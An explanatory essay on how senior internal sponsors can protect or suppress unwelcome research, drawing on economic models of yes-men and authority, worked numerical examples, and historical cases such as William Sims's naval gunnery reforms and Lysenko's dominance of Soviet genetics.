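# Do senior sponsors protect or suppress unwelcome research inside organisations?

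## What is an internal sponsor, and what does one control?

Many large organisations employ researchers to study their own products and policies, or the effects of these on other people. Central banks have economists who evaluate monetary policy, drug companies have toxicologists, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have safety teams, which study or limit harm from the company's own systems. These groups seldom earn money. They depend on someone senior for their budget and access to data, and usually need approval to publish. The person who provides these is the group's internal sponsor, or patron.

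The employer pays the group to find faults, but the group often needs the goodwill of the people whose work it may criticise. A sponsor can use the same power over the group to keep unwelcome research going or to stop it.

### The terms

A sponsor is a senior person inside an organisation whose backing a research group needs for its resources, standing or permission to publish. In an invented food company, for example, the chief scientific officer funds the nutrition unit from her budget and speaks for it among the executives. An unwelcome finding is a result that threatens the plans, revenue, reputation or beliefs of someone with power over the group. The nutrition unit would have one if it discovered that the company's best-selling cereal raises children's blood sugar far more than the advertising implies.

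Protection means using a sponsor's power to keep a group funded, staffed, informed or free to report when others object. For example, the chief scientific officer protects a unit when she refuses the head of cereals' demand to cut half its staff. Suppression means preventing, denying resources to, altering, delaying or withholding research because its result is unwelcome. The chief scientific officer suppresses research if she then tells the unit to hold its report until the spring advertising campaign is over. Self-censorship occurs when researchers drop topics or soften results because they expect disapproval, without anyone telling them to, as when one of the unit's scientists leaves cereal out of his study plan the next year. One person can protect and suppress the same study, as the chief scientific officer does in this example.

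Most of the arguments about the definition of suppression are over the word "because". Martin (1999), in *Suppressing Research Data*, calls an act direct suppression only if it conflicts with the norms of research practice and the person responsible has a financial, bureaucratic, ideological or career stake in the outcome. The suppressor need not be conscious of doing it. Martin admits that "norms" is vague. Censorship is normal inside a military laboratory, so by local standards only unusually heavy censorship would count as suppression, although scientists outside would call all of it suppression. A company with a strict approval rule could excuse a good deal on the same reasoning, so it seems better to judge an act by the reason for it than by whether house rules allowed it.

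The Silencing Science Tracker, a public list of actions by American governments against science, uses a looser definition. According to the text reproduced by The Living Library, an online digest, it counts any action that has the effect of restricting research or the publication or use of scientific information, so an honest budget cut would count. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, return to motive and define censorship as obstructing ideas "for reasons other than low scientific quality". They also point out that the motive may be kind. A department head, for example, might warn a young researcher off a topic to protect his career. Protecting a researcher can therefore suppress research, so it matters whether a sponsor is protecting the person, the group or the finding.

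### Funders, mentors, champions and boards

An outside funder, such as a foundation, can attach conditions to its money, but it does not set salaries, own the servers or sit in the meeting where managers discuss the result. Outside money can also weaken an internal sponsor's control. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2018) argue in *Autonomy and Authority in Public Research Organisations* that the balance of authority between managers and researchers depends mainly on an organisation's structure, but also varies with where the funds come from and who has them to spend. They are writing about public institutes, but a corporate team with its own grant would presumably gain some autonomy too.

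Writers on careers use "sponsor" in another sense. Dementia Researcher, a British site for dementia scientists, describes a mentor as someone who gives advice and a sponsor as someone who uses influence to advance a junior colleague's career. *Supporting careers*, a guide from Australia's Workplace Gender Equality Agency (WGEA), adds that such a sponsor must have more power than the protégé. The sponsor of a research group also needs power, but uses it to support a body of work and may do nothing for any particular member's promotion.

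Champions usually rank below sponsors. Smith (2007), in *The Politics of Innovation*, describes the product champion as typically a middle manager who pushes an idea energetically and risks their own position for it. The senior backer, whom Smith calls a "godfather", contributes vision, credibility, protection and resources, mostly behind the scenes and without joining the project team. *Teamwork for innovation*, another paper, describes a similar pair, the "power promotor" and the "technology promotor", who together overcome unwillingness and ignorance. This literature is about new products that a company hopes to sell. Its lessons apply only partly to a team that looks for faults in existing products, because that team has less to offer its backer in return.

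A board of directors outranks every manager, including the sponsor, and can demand a report that the sponsor would rather withhold. But boards meet only a few times a year and depend heavily on what managers tell them. Whether directors ever hear from the researchers depends on the reporting line, the chain of people who set a group's budget, judge its staff and receive its results. Some organisations use dual reporting, in which the group answers to management for daily matters and to a board or outside body for its findings.

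### Six points at which a sponsor can act

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez apply this distinction to research organisations and note that real authority depends on information and expertise. A sponsor who cannot follow the statistics may have the right to overrule a method but never do so, whereas refusing to fill a vacancy takes no expertise. Sponsors therefore probably have less control over how researchers work than over the conditions around the work. Those conditions cover most of the six points: choice of topic, money and staff, access to data or computing power, wording, permission to release, and use of the result in decisions.

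On choice of topic, a helpful sponsor puts the awkward question on the work plan and tells the head of cereals that the unit will study sugar even if he objects. A harmful one removes the question or keeps asking for something else. Smith repeats an old warning from research on laboratories that a senior person's coaching can "degenerate into idea domination". Drawing on earlier work, Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez distinguish strategic autonomy, the freedom to set one's own agenda, from operational autonomy, the freedom to choose the means once somebody has set the problem. A group can have full operational autonomy, and call itself independent in good faith, while someone else picks every question. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2009) use the title term for research that stays unfunded, incomplete or ignored although outside groups think it worth doing. Such gaps are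 not always a sponsor's fault because, as Martin observes, one way of thinking is sometimes so dominant that nobody has thought of the question.

A topic on the plan needs money and staff to become a study. A sponsor can help by keeping the budget steady in a bad year, replacing people who leave, and refusing to lend the best analyst to another department. Harm can be hard to spot, as when posts stay empty, a two-year project gets six months, or a reorganisation scatters the team. Researchers may stop noticing it. *Invisibilizing politics*, an ethnography of laboratory scientists, describes leaders who repeatedly make it seem legitimate to abandon unfinished projects, and staff who come to accept that unfunded work should be left undone.

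Access to data or computing power is the main reason for doing research inside an organisation. The nutrition unit can see recipes and complaint records that no university could get, and a safety team can test an AI system before its public release if someone allots the computing time. A sponsor can help by approving a request for data and overruling the department that owns it, or hinder by leaving the request unanswered or granting a sample too small to settle the question. Outsiders can rarely replace the data an organisation withholds because, according to Martin, creating new data is laborious and expensive.

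A sponsor can also influence a group's framing, meaning the terms in which it presents its work. A sponsor who knows the executives can suggest a framing that gets the work read, such as "product quality" instead of "fairness". The same sponsor can insist that an uncomfortable sentence stay in the summary, or can remove it. Martin reports that many government and corporate research organisations require authors to submit reports to their superiors before publication, and that the changes can extend to single words and to references to particular authors. Some of these edits are ordinary quality control, but an outsider who sees only the final text cannot tell which. Researchers also learn what their superiors will object to and censor their own first drafts so that no changes are necessary.

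Permission to release covers whether a report goes to a journal, who else in the company may read it, and whether a regulator gets a copy. A sponsor can help research by approving a paper over the lawyers' objections, or harm it by refusing release, restricting the paper to a few readers, or delaying it until after the decision it might have affected. In the extreme case, the tobacco industry did much research with the explicit intention of not publishing it, according to *A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program*.

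The last point a sponsor can control is whether the result is used in decisions. This is easy to overlook because by then the research exists and may even be public, but a group could be free at the other five points and still change nothing. A sponsor can raise the finding in the meeting where the decision is made, or make a product launch wait for it. A sponsor can also thank the researchers warmly and do nothing. Martin lists several ways to reduce the effect of openly available research, including ignoring it, discrediting it, burying it in contrary data and drawing attention to something else.

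Intervening is easier for a sponsor at some of the six points than at others. A sponsor can drop a topic with one remark in a planning meeting, but blocking a finished paper means overruling authors who already have the results and may resign in protest. A sponsor who wants to avoid trouble therefore has good reason to act early, when outsiders see least.

### Why so little of this is visible

A study that nobody started leaves no manuscript, no rejected draft and often no email. Where a study does exist, Martin says its suppression can be "a doubly secret process", since both the data and the suppression stay hidden. The manager does not want attention, and the researcher does not want more trouble. Self-censorship leaves even less evidence, because researchers may not be aware that they are doing it. In a magazine article, Martin (1993) wrote that dramatic dismissals give a misleading impression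 of suppression, and that the most common tactics are probably blocked publications and blocked appointments, which are extremely hard to document. He based this judgement on fifteen years of studying such disputes, and said that nobody had done a systematic survey.

Protection is, if anything, harder to see. When a manager allows a talk that a more nervous manager would have cancelled, observers see only the talk. Martin suggests that refusing to suppress may be among the most important responses to suppression, but that it appears not to have been studied because it often involves not doing something. The title of Repenning and Sterman's 2001 article on process improvement in companies, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describes the general problem. Discretion makes protection even harder to see, since a sponsor who has fought off three attempts to close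 a group may prefer that the group never learns of them.

Even when it is clear what happened to a piece of research, the reason can remain in doubt. Organisations turn down plenty of research because it is weak or money is short. Clark and colleagues observe that nobody can check whether reviewers would have been kinder if the same methods had given a different answer. Reviewers can misjudge their own motives, and authors whose work deserved rejection can sincerely believe that someone censored them. Martin offers some signs of suppression. Threatening results may get rougher treatment than harmless ones of similar quality. A reprimand may arrive just after a researcher has spoken to the press. The organisation or industry may also have a history of similar incidents. None of these is proof, and Martin thinks definitive proof is out of reach because almost nobody admits to suppressing research.

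### The kinds of evidence

Economists use models to work out what a self-interested sponsor would do with given powers and rewards. These models can reveal a mechanism that no participant would admit to, but their conclusions follow from the assumed motives, and a model alone cannot show how often the mechanism operates.

Histories provide much better evidence of motive and the order of events, but they are prone to selection bias. All three projects Smith examined succeeded, so a reader cannot tell how many others had an equally powerful backer and failed. He also found several versions of what happened with one of the three, the Sony Walkman.

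Surveys reach ordinary staff whom no historian will write about, and self-censorship is hard to study without asking people about it. Surveys record what people noticed and are willing to say. Smith decided against a survey for his own subject because questionnaires would be unlikely to uncover covert backing from senior people.

Statistical comparisons between groups that depend heavily on a sponsor and groups that depend less can reveal a slant across hundreds of papers that no single paper would show. But the groups usually differ in other ways too, so the sponsor may not be the cause. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez, drawing on an earlier review, note that it is difficult to attribute changes in research to changes in how institutions govern it. Comparing finished papers also misses every topic that nobody took up.

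Counts of reported incidents are less reliable than they look. Scientific American's *New Climate Censorship Tracker Comes Online* reported that the Silencing Science Tracker launched in 2018 with 96 entries, compiled from media reports. By January 2026 it had more than 700, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Silencing Science Tracker Revamped Amid Trump Administration's Attacks on Science* (2026). But the tracker now covers eight more years, and since 2019 it has included state and local governments as well as the federal government. The rise may well reflect more suppression, but the totals alone cannot show how much.

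Leaked documents and court records come closest to what managers wrote when they didn't expect outsiders to read it. Which documents surface depends on who leaked and who sued. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* warns that its files may not represent everything the companies held, and that they leave out firms the litigation did not touch. Companies also destroy papers, which is why *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* describes its own findings as probably conservative. They withhold other papers as legally privileged, which affected *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. That paper also cautions that the written record alone could not show that what the companies presented had produced a particular outcome.

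## Why would a sponsor shield some findings and bury others?

A sponsor can slant research without giving orders if the researchers know that she will judge their work and have some idea of what she thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled how this can happen even in a firm that wants accurate reports. The firm needs an employee to work hard at finding something out but has no objective measure of the result, so it can only compare the report with what the employee's superior already believes. Paying for agreement does reward hard work, because two people who have both looked carefully should reach conclusions close to the truth, and so close to each other. But it also rewards anyone who can guess the superior's opinion and move the report towards it.

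The problem in this model comes from the pay scheme, so it can arise even when the superior is neither vain nor dishonest. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its employees stay honest. He also found that the desire to conform tends to make decisions more centralised, presumably because superiors gain little by waiting for reports that repeat their own opinions.

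### A worked example of shading

The following example is loosely based on Prendergast's model, but its numbers do not come from his paper. The nutrition unit of the invented food company is studying how a cereal affects children's health, on a scale where negative numbers mean harm and positive numbers mean benefit. The researcher's evidence is the true effect plus his error. The chief scientific officer's opinion is the true effect plus her error, and the researcher's guess at her opinion is that opinion plus noise. The true effect, the two errors and the noise are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

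An honest researcher who wants the best estimate of the truth should consider the officer's opinion, because she may know something he does not. The standard method weights each source by one divided by the variance of its error. His evidence and the starting assumption that the effect is about zero each get a weight of 1. His guess at her opinion gets only 0.5 because it contains two errors, hers and the noise. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.5 gives an honest estimate of 0.4 times the evidence plus 0.2 times the guessed view.

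A researcher who wants to match the officer has to forecast her opinion instead, putting weight *a* on the evidence and *c* on the guess. The evidence has a variance of 2, the guess has a variance of 3, and the covariance between them is 1. The covariance with her opinion is 1 for the evidence and 2 for the guess. The best weights therefore solve 2*a* + *c* = 1 and *a* + 3*c* = 2, which gives *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.6.

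Now suppose the evidence is −2, which points to clear harm, and the researcher guesses that the officer's view is +1. The honest estimate is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, but the estimate that would please the officer is −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2. The unit therefore reports a small benefit instead of harm.

If the researcher cannot guess what the officer thinks, his evidence is the best guide to both the truth and her opinion. Both reports are then 0.5 times the evidence, or −1, and there is no distortion. At the other extreme, she might announce her opinion before he starts. The table compares the three situations, and its last two columns give the average squared error of each kind of report over many studies.

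| What the researcher knows of her view | Honest report | Pleasing report | Error if honest | Error if pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A noisy guess of +1 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Her exact view, +1 | −0.33 | +1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Knowing more about the officer's opinion makes an honest researcher more accurate, but it makes one who wants to please the officer less accurate. A researcher who knows the officer's view exactly and repeats it has an average squared error of 1, the same as someone who does no research and writes "no effect" on every report.

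The officer could correct for the flattery, but only imprecisely. In the middle case, if she knew exactly how he shaded his reports, she could subtract 0.6 times her own opinion and scale up the remainder. But she does not know his guess, and the scaling triples the noise in it. She would recover his evidence with an error variance of 10, compared with 1.25 if he had reported honestly.

### Reasons to agree, and to disagree

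*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on Prendergast's paper, raises the good objection that bosses who wanted accurate reports would hide their opinions until the last possible moment, whereas bosses who have yes men usually make their opinions plain. The post's explanation is that a manager whose staff keep contradicting him looks incompetent to his own superiors, so he has reason to let his staff know what he thinks while appearing to welcome dissent. This is speculation, but it fits a sponsor who has to defend a research group to other executives.

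Researchers may also conform even when no one pays them to agree. Boot, Milbourn and Thakor (2002), in *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting*, describe a vice president who asks an analyst to assess a project. If the analyst recommends rejection, the vice president cannot tell whether the project is bad or the analyst is bad at the job. The surer she was that the project was good, the more she doubts the analyst.

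An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all analysts are talented and never err, while the rest are wrong 30% of the time. The vice president thinks a project is 90% likely to be good. If analysts report honestly, a recommendation to reject lowers the chance that the analyst is talented from 50% to about 23%, and a recommendation to accept raises it to about 58%. If she thought the project equally likely to be good or bad, neither recommendation would change her opinion of the analyst. Analysts who care about their reputations therefore have the most reason to stay quiet when the boss is most certain, which is also when an unwelcome finding would be most surprising.

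In Boot and colleagues' model, the vice president sees how accepted projects turn out, but rejected projects never produce a result. An analyst who wrongly rejects a project she already disliked therefore can't be found out. Similarly, nobody learns whether an abandoned line of research would have held up.

But subordinates can also face pressure to disagree. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that when only the subordinate knows how good his information is, he may defy an instruction so that others think he is able. Researchers might be especially prone to this, because they build their reputations partly by finding what others missed. A "no man" is unreliable too, because he exaggerates his disagreement for the same reason that a yes man hides it.

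Theorists also disagree about how much damage the incentive to conform must do. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply to Prendergast that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports. Few research groups are likely to have such a contract with their sponsor, whose favours are mostly informal. In *On young Turks and yes men*, Häfner and Taylor (2022) model advice about how much to invest and find that paying for research tempts the adviser to misstate the size of a result but not its direction. The flipped sign in the cereal example should therefore not be expected everywhere, because it depends on a reward for matching one person's opinion and on evidence that points the opposite way. Central banks are a place to check whether real research drifts towards leaders' opinions, since the leaders of Germany's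 Bundesbank and those of other central banks have held different views of the same policies.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

The sponsor can overrule the people who write reports, as well as judge what they write. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use the difference between formal and real authority to explain when she would want to overrule them.

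"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who must choose one project from several. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth, and each may prefer a different one. If the boss has learned enough, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse, and this gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority. The subordinate's real authority grows when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent. For example, a chief scientific officer with twelve research units probably approves most of their study plans after reading the first page.

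A sponsor might go further and promise not to overrule. Suppose the researcher gains *b* if his preferred study goes ahead, and the officer has a 50% chance of being informed enough to impose her own choice. While she keeps the right to overrule, his effort to find the best study matters only in the half of cases where she is uninformed, so it is worth 0.5*b* to him. Suppose also that her preferred study would be worth half as much to him as his own. If she gives up the right, his effort always counts, and all he forgoes is the 0.25*b* he could have expected by leaving the choice to her. The effort is now worth 0.75*b*, and he will work harder. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Aghion and Tirole's equations.)

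The sponsor gains this extra initiative but loses control. When both are informed and disagree, she has to accept the subordinate's choice. She also has less reason to learn about the subject, since she could not act on what she learned. For these reasons, Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate, or that they trust the subordinate to make as they would. They add that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal.

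Most sponsors don't formally promise to leave researchers alone, but they may acquire a reputation for doing so. According to Aghion and Tirole, a patient superior who deals with many subordinates can become known for overruling them only "in important matters", because each needless intervention would discourage the others. In a one-off dealing, such restraint would not be credible, and an informed boss would overrule whenever she disagreed. This is encouraging for research groups that expect to work with the same sponsor for years, but the sponsor decides what counts as important. A study showing that her flagship product harms children would surely count, so a researcher cannot infer from ten years of light supervision that she would let that study through.

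A sponsor's authority to overrule researchers also affects what she hears. Suppose a researcher has an early hint that would make it easier for the sponsor to investigate the matter herself. He gains by passing it on if their aims are similar, but if their aims differ enough, the hint mainly helps her overrule him, so he keeps it to himself. Aghion and Tirole find that when aims differ widely, subordinates who cannot be overruled communicate more. A sponsor who insists on approving everything may therefore learn of trouble later than one who does not.

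A board might respond by checking the sponsor's decisions more closely. But Prendergast and Topel warn in *Favoritism in Organizations* that monitoring supervisors directly can itself create yes men. They give this as one reason firms use bureaucratic rules to allocate rewards, although the rules are inefficient in other ways.

### When should researchers set their own agenda?

A sponsor who directs research closely can stop people from pursuing puzzles just because they enjoy them. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, weigh this benefit against the cost of employing scientists who dislike being told what to do. They treat a university as a commitment to leave choices to the scientist, which a firm cannot make.

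Their example is a drug that needs ten successful stages of research and will be worth $10 billion if all ten succeed. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with the $10 billion, so the firm wants every scientist working on the drug. At the first stage, the chance that the nine later stages will all succeed might be one in a thousand, so success at that stage is worth only about $10 million. If scientists who can be told what to work on cost $200,000 a year and those who choose for themselves cost $100,000, it may be better to hire the second group and accept that some will work on other things. In the simplest version of the model, directing scientists is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than *z*, where *p* is the chance that a scientist on the useful task succeeds, *V* is the value of success at that stage, and *z* is the extra pay a scientist would want for doing the task he likes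 less.

Taking control too soon can lower a project's chance of success. In one of their numerical examples, with eight stages, the best plan leaves the first three to academic scientists, and the project succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over after the first stage, it hires fewer scientists because each costs more, and the success rate falls to 4.4%. A firm may also ignore promising side branches of the research that are too far from a product to justify the higher wages it pays.

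Some evidence supports the premise that scientists value control. Aghion and colleagues cite Stern, who compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and estimated that freer jobs paid less, by roughly 20–30% of salary. They suspect the true value of freedom is greater, because people who would refuse a company job at any wage are missing from the comparison.

Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google reportedly gave certain employees one day a week for their own research. But in their model, a boss who can choose how much effort to put into supervision puts in more as the project nears its payoff, so researchers lose freedom when their work begins to affect money. The model is about inventing products, so it applies imperfectly to people who look for faults in them, whose most valuable result may be stopping a launch. Still, a sponsor would probably ignore an exploratory study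 of sugar for two years and take a close interest a month before the new cereal goes on sale.

### A rule for releasing a finding

None of these models deals directly with a finished study that the sponsor wishes did not exist. A simple rule, again only an illustration, can describe the choice of a sponsor who cares about nothing but her own interests. Let *C* be the cost to her of releasing the finding now. Let *q* be the chance that it comes out anyway if she buries it, and let *L* be her loss if people then learn that she did so. Burying has an expected cost of *q* times *L*, so she releases the finding when

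*qL* > *C*.

With *L* = 10 and *C* = 3, the threshold is *q* = 0.3. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of exposure, she expects to lose 1 by burying the finding and 3 by releasing it, so she buries it. At 50%, she expects to lose 5 by burying it, so she releases it. If she would lose more than 10 by releasing it, she buries it even when exposure is certain, because she still loses less that way.

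The sponsor can change *q* as well as respond to it. She can send the report to three people instead of thirty, or stop the study before it produces any numbers. Stopping early also reduces *L*, because nobody can later prove that she knew the result. On this account, a sponsor who fears exposure may commission less research rather than become more open. Giving outsiders access to the data raises *q*, and she would find that harder to undo.

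Her decision also depends on how long she expects to stay in the job. If the cereal's harms will take eight years to become public and she plans to retire in three, most of *L* falls on her successor, while *C* falls on her now. Early release would then benefit the company but not her. She also has options between releasing and burying the finding. For example, she might publish it with a softer summary, which lowers *C* and gives her an answer if anyone later accuses her of hiding it.

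### Whom the finding hurts

How much releasing a finding harms its sponsor, *C*, depends heavily on whose plans the finding threatens. Suppose the chief scientific officer approved the cereal's recipe herself. Publishing the blood-sugar study would damage her record, and *C* might well be 3. If the head of cereals chose the recipe over her objections, publishing the same study would mean only some awkward meetings for her, and *C* is perhaps 0.5. With *L* still at 10, she releases it whenever the chance of exposure is above 5%. If releasing it helps her win an argument about next year's budget, *C* is negative and she will release it even if it could never leak.

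The other models also lead to the testable prediction that sponsors will shield work that is unwelcome to others and resist work that is unwelcome to themselves. In one, researchers shade their findings towards the officer's opinion, so they have no need to soften a result that embarrasses a department the officer already distrusts. In another, a sponsor overrules only in important matters, and she will find damage to her own programme more important than damage to someone else's.

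A sponsor's response is harder to predict when a finding threatens her own superior, such as the chief executive. She may have done nothing wrong, but she could lose that person's support by releasing the study, so whether she protects it depends on how secure her position is. Her response is also harder to predict when a finding hurts the whole company, because a sponsor with a large shareholding loses money even if her own department comes out well.

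Shielding under this rule can also mislead people. If the officer defends every study of other departments' products and never approves a study of her own department's products, each paper may be sound, but together they give a false picture of where the company's problems are. The researchers could sincerely call her brave, because they have seen her fight for them several times.

To test the prediction fairly, researchers have to decide whom a finding hurts before they look at what happened to it. Otherwise they can explain any suppressed study by discovering afterwards that the sponsor had something to lose. The most useful cases are those where the same sponsor handled two findings of similar quality, one harmful to her and one harmful to a rival. It would count against the prediction if a sponsor released evidence against her own project when it was unlikely to leak, or if she let colleagues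 bury a study that hurt only them when she could easily have saved it.

### What the models leave out

These models leave out the reluctance many people feel about lying. In an experiment on biased advice, Chung and Harbaugh found that most subjects showed some limited aversion to lying, and that making an expert's incentives transparent can improve communication but need not remove the bias. *Shirking and Motivations in Firms* (Minkler 2002) reports a national survey in which 82.7% of respondents said they would very likely keep an agreement to work hard even if their employer could hardly monitor them. They ranked moral motives first, then intrinsic motives, peer pressure and, last, positive incentives. People tend to flatter themselves in such surveys, and working hard is different from reporting a result that could end one's career. Still, *qL* does not include the guilt that a sponsor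 with a conscience would feel about burying a finding. Such a sponsor might release it even if *q* were zero.

The models include professional pride only as a preference for choosing one's own projects. But pride also makes researchers care what peers elsewhere think of their methods, and a sponsor who was once a scientist may share that concern. Pride can also work against openness, as when a sponsor resists a finding because it contradicts the paper that established her reputation.

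Honest doubt about quality is the hardest omission to deal with, because it can look exactly like self-interest. In the cereal example, a researcher who ignored the officer would report −1, and an honest one who took her view into account would report −0.6. Good reasoning therefore requires some movement towards her opinion, and only the further movement from −0.6 to +0.2 is flattery. The officer is in a similar position when she receives a report that contradicts her beliefs. Surprising results are wrong more often than expected ones, and she may ask for another six months of checks because she really thinks the unit has made a mistake.

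## What does a sponsor's protection secure, and what happens when the sponsor leaves?

A superior who rejects a surprising result may sincerely believe that he has tested it. Around 1900, the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance ran an experiment and concluded that a new way of aiming guns was impossible, although British crews were already using it. Lieutenant William Sims had sent the Bureau the British results. The Navy accepted the method only after President Theodore Roosevelt supported him, though the evidence had hardly changed since its refusal.

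### Sims and the gunnery reports

Before 1898, a naval gunner set his barrel at the angle for the estimated range, waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Morison (1950), in an article better known as *Gunfire at Sea*, describes how the British captain Percy Scott developed continuous-aim firing. On a rough day Scott noticed that one gunner was shooting better than the rest because he kept turning his elevating gear to follow the target. Scott changed the gears so that every gunner could do the same, and remounted the telescopic sight so that it no longer recoiled into the gunner's eye.

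Sims met Scott on the China Station in 1900, copied the system on his own ship and wrote 13 reports to Washington over two years. He gave Scott's scores and his own, explained the training, and said American gears and sights were not good enough.

At first the bureaus filed the reports and did not reply. Sims then made his language more offensive and sent copies to other officers, so that the reports would be "dangerous documents to leave neglected in the files". This drew a reply from the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, who said that American equipment was as good as British, that any bad shooting was therefore the fault of the officers who trained the gunners, and that continuous aim was impossible anyway. In the Bureau's test, five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the Bureau had run the test on dry land. At sea, a gun's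 inertia helps the gunner hold it steady while the ship rolls. When Sims persisted, officials called him an egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence.

Morison thinks the officials had three motives: honest disbelief, attachment to equipment they had designed, and a wish to protect the Navy's way of life. The disbelief is hard to separate from the other two motives, but if the bureau had only doubted Sims, it could have repeated its test on a ship.

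Sims wrote to Roosevelt in November 1901, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *William Sowden Sims*. Roosevelt ordered a test of the Atlantic Fleet, which scored 13% when the British were scoring 80–85%. In 1902 he brought Sims home as Inspector of Target Practice, a post Sims held for more than six years. Roosevelt thus gave Sims a fair test, a job with authority over training, and a way to bypass the bureaus. The bad scores did Roosevelt little harm, because he had been president for only two months and had not designed the guns. This fits the prediction that sponsors shield work that is unwelcome to others, although Roosevelt was not a complete outsider, having once been Assistant Secretary of the Navy.

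Accounts differ on how much gunnery improved, but on either account below, the Bureau had been badly wrong. Morison says that accuracy rose by about 3,000% in six years. In 1899, five ships fired at an old lightship for five minutes each from 1,600 yards and hit it twice. Six years later, one gunner hit a target 75 feet by 25 feet fifteen times in a minute from the same distance. This compares a poor result by a whole squadron with an excellent one by a single gunner. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives more modest figures, crediting Sims with doubling the speed of hits and making fire five times as effective overall.

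Roosevelt's help also made Sims enemies. Morison writes that the Navy could neither conceal nor heal the bitterness and suspicion. In January 1909, shortly before leaving office, Roosevelt gave Sims command of the battleship *Minnesota* in a letter to his Navy secretary, Truman Handy Newberry. According to Armstrong's *Smashing Idols*, this put Sims ahead of several more senior officers and won him no friends. In December 1910 Sims said at a dinner in London that Britain and the United States should defend each other, which contradicted the policy of Roosevelt's successor, William Taft. The Navy censured him and sent him to the Naval War College, in what Armstrong calls "genteel exile".

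It isn't clear that Sims's enemies damaged his career once his protector had gone. Taft would have had reason to reprimand any officer for that speech, and Hone (2013), in *A WWI Naval Officer's Story*, says that Sims went to the college when his tour on the *Minnesota* was over and thrived there. Sims later commanded the American naval forces in Europe during the First World War.

Even with Roosevelt's support, Sims and his allies failed to get one senior admiral put in charge of the Navy's bureaus. Roosevelt called a conference in 1908 to discuss their complaints. The officers agreed on how to design future ships, but neither they nor Congress could agree on the new admiral. A president could order target practice on his own authority, but this reform needed the consent of people who stood to lose from it.

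Hone also complains that Morison concentrates too much on Sims. The admiral commanding in Asia had made sure that Sims's papers reached Washington, and the head of the Bureau of Navigation arranged Sims's appointment as inspector. Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, gives much of the credit for modernising the Navy to Albert Niblack, who was inspector before Sims. Sims already had some senior support, and Roosevelt's backing probably decided the outcome. By the time Roosevelt left office, the Navy had trained its gunners in the new method and was promoting gunnery officers faster, so the method no longer needed a president to defend it.

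### Does backing make a warning heard?

Roosevelt's backing worked on officials who regarded Sims as an enemy, and an experiment on internal auditors suggests that backing may be most useful against such hostility. Internal auditors check their own organisation's work and warn managers about problems. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors...?* examined why managers ignore these warnings. In the experiment, 93 postgraduate accounting students in Belgium imagined running a pensions software project at an insurance company, with an expected gain of €60 million. An auditor then reported serious problems and recommended a change of course.

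Each student read one of four versions of the story. Johnson was either a trusted partner of project teams or an opponent known for embarrassing them. The executive board either followed up on his recommendations personally or ignored them. The students then decided whether to continue the project as planned.

Fifteen of the forms were unusable, leaving 78. On average, the board's support made no difference to whether students continued. Its coefficient in the regression was −0.016, compared with −0.414 for having Johnson as a partner, so students listened much more to someone they trusted. Support helped when Johnson was an opponent, but it seemed to backfire when he was a partner, making students somewhat more likely to ignore him. The paper suggests that the board's close attention may have made students think about what they would lose by ignoring the auditor, and people thinking about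 losses often take more risks. Another possibility is that a partner's warning seems less friendly when the board backs it.

The participants were students with an average age of 22.6 and about three months of work experience. Each group had roughly 20 people, so the backfiring could easily be a fluke. The paper also cites studies of real organisations in Israel, Ethiopia and Belgium, which found that auditors with management's support were more effective or better accepted. But managers may prefer to support auditors who are already good at their jobs. The experiment avoids that problem, but it asked people with almost no experience of management to pretend to be managers.

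Project champions may be better at keeping projects alive than at making them good. Stephen Markham, who studied champions in industrial research and development, found that they won colleagues over largely through personal relationships. In *The Breakfast of Champions* (1998), he and Abbie Griffin found only indirect links between champions and a company's overall performance.

It is hard to be sure how much championing helps, because champions choose their projects. Championing will look more effective than it is if they pick the most promising projects, and less effective if they fight for ones that managers already want to cancel. Survival alone has some value for unwelcome research, since an unfinished study cannot persuade anyone, but a powerful backer can also keep a bad project going.

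### Geneticists in an atomic energy institute

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and taught that organisms could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. He had Stalin's personal support. After a meeting that Lysenko organised in August 1948, most geneticists lost their jobs and officials destroyed genetics textbooks, according to Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*. Nikita Khrushchev denounced much of Stalin's record but kept backing Lysenko, whose dominance lasted until Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

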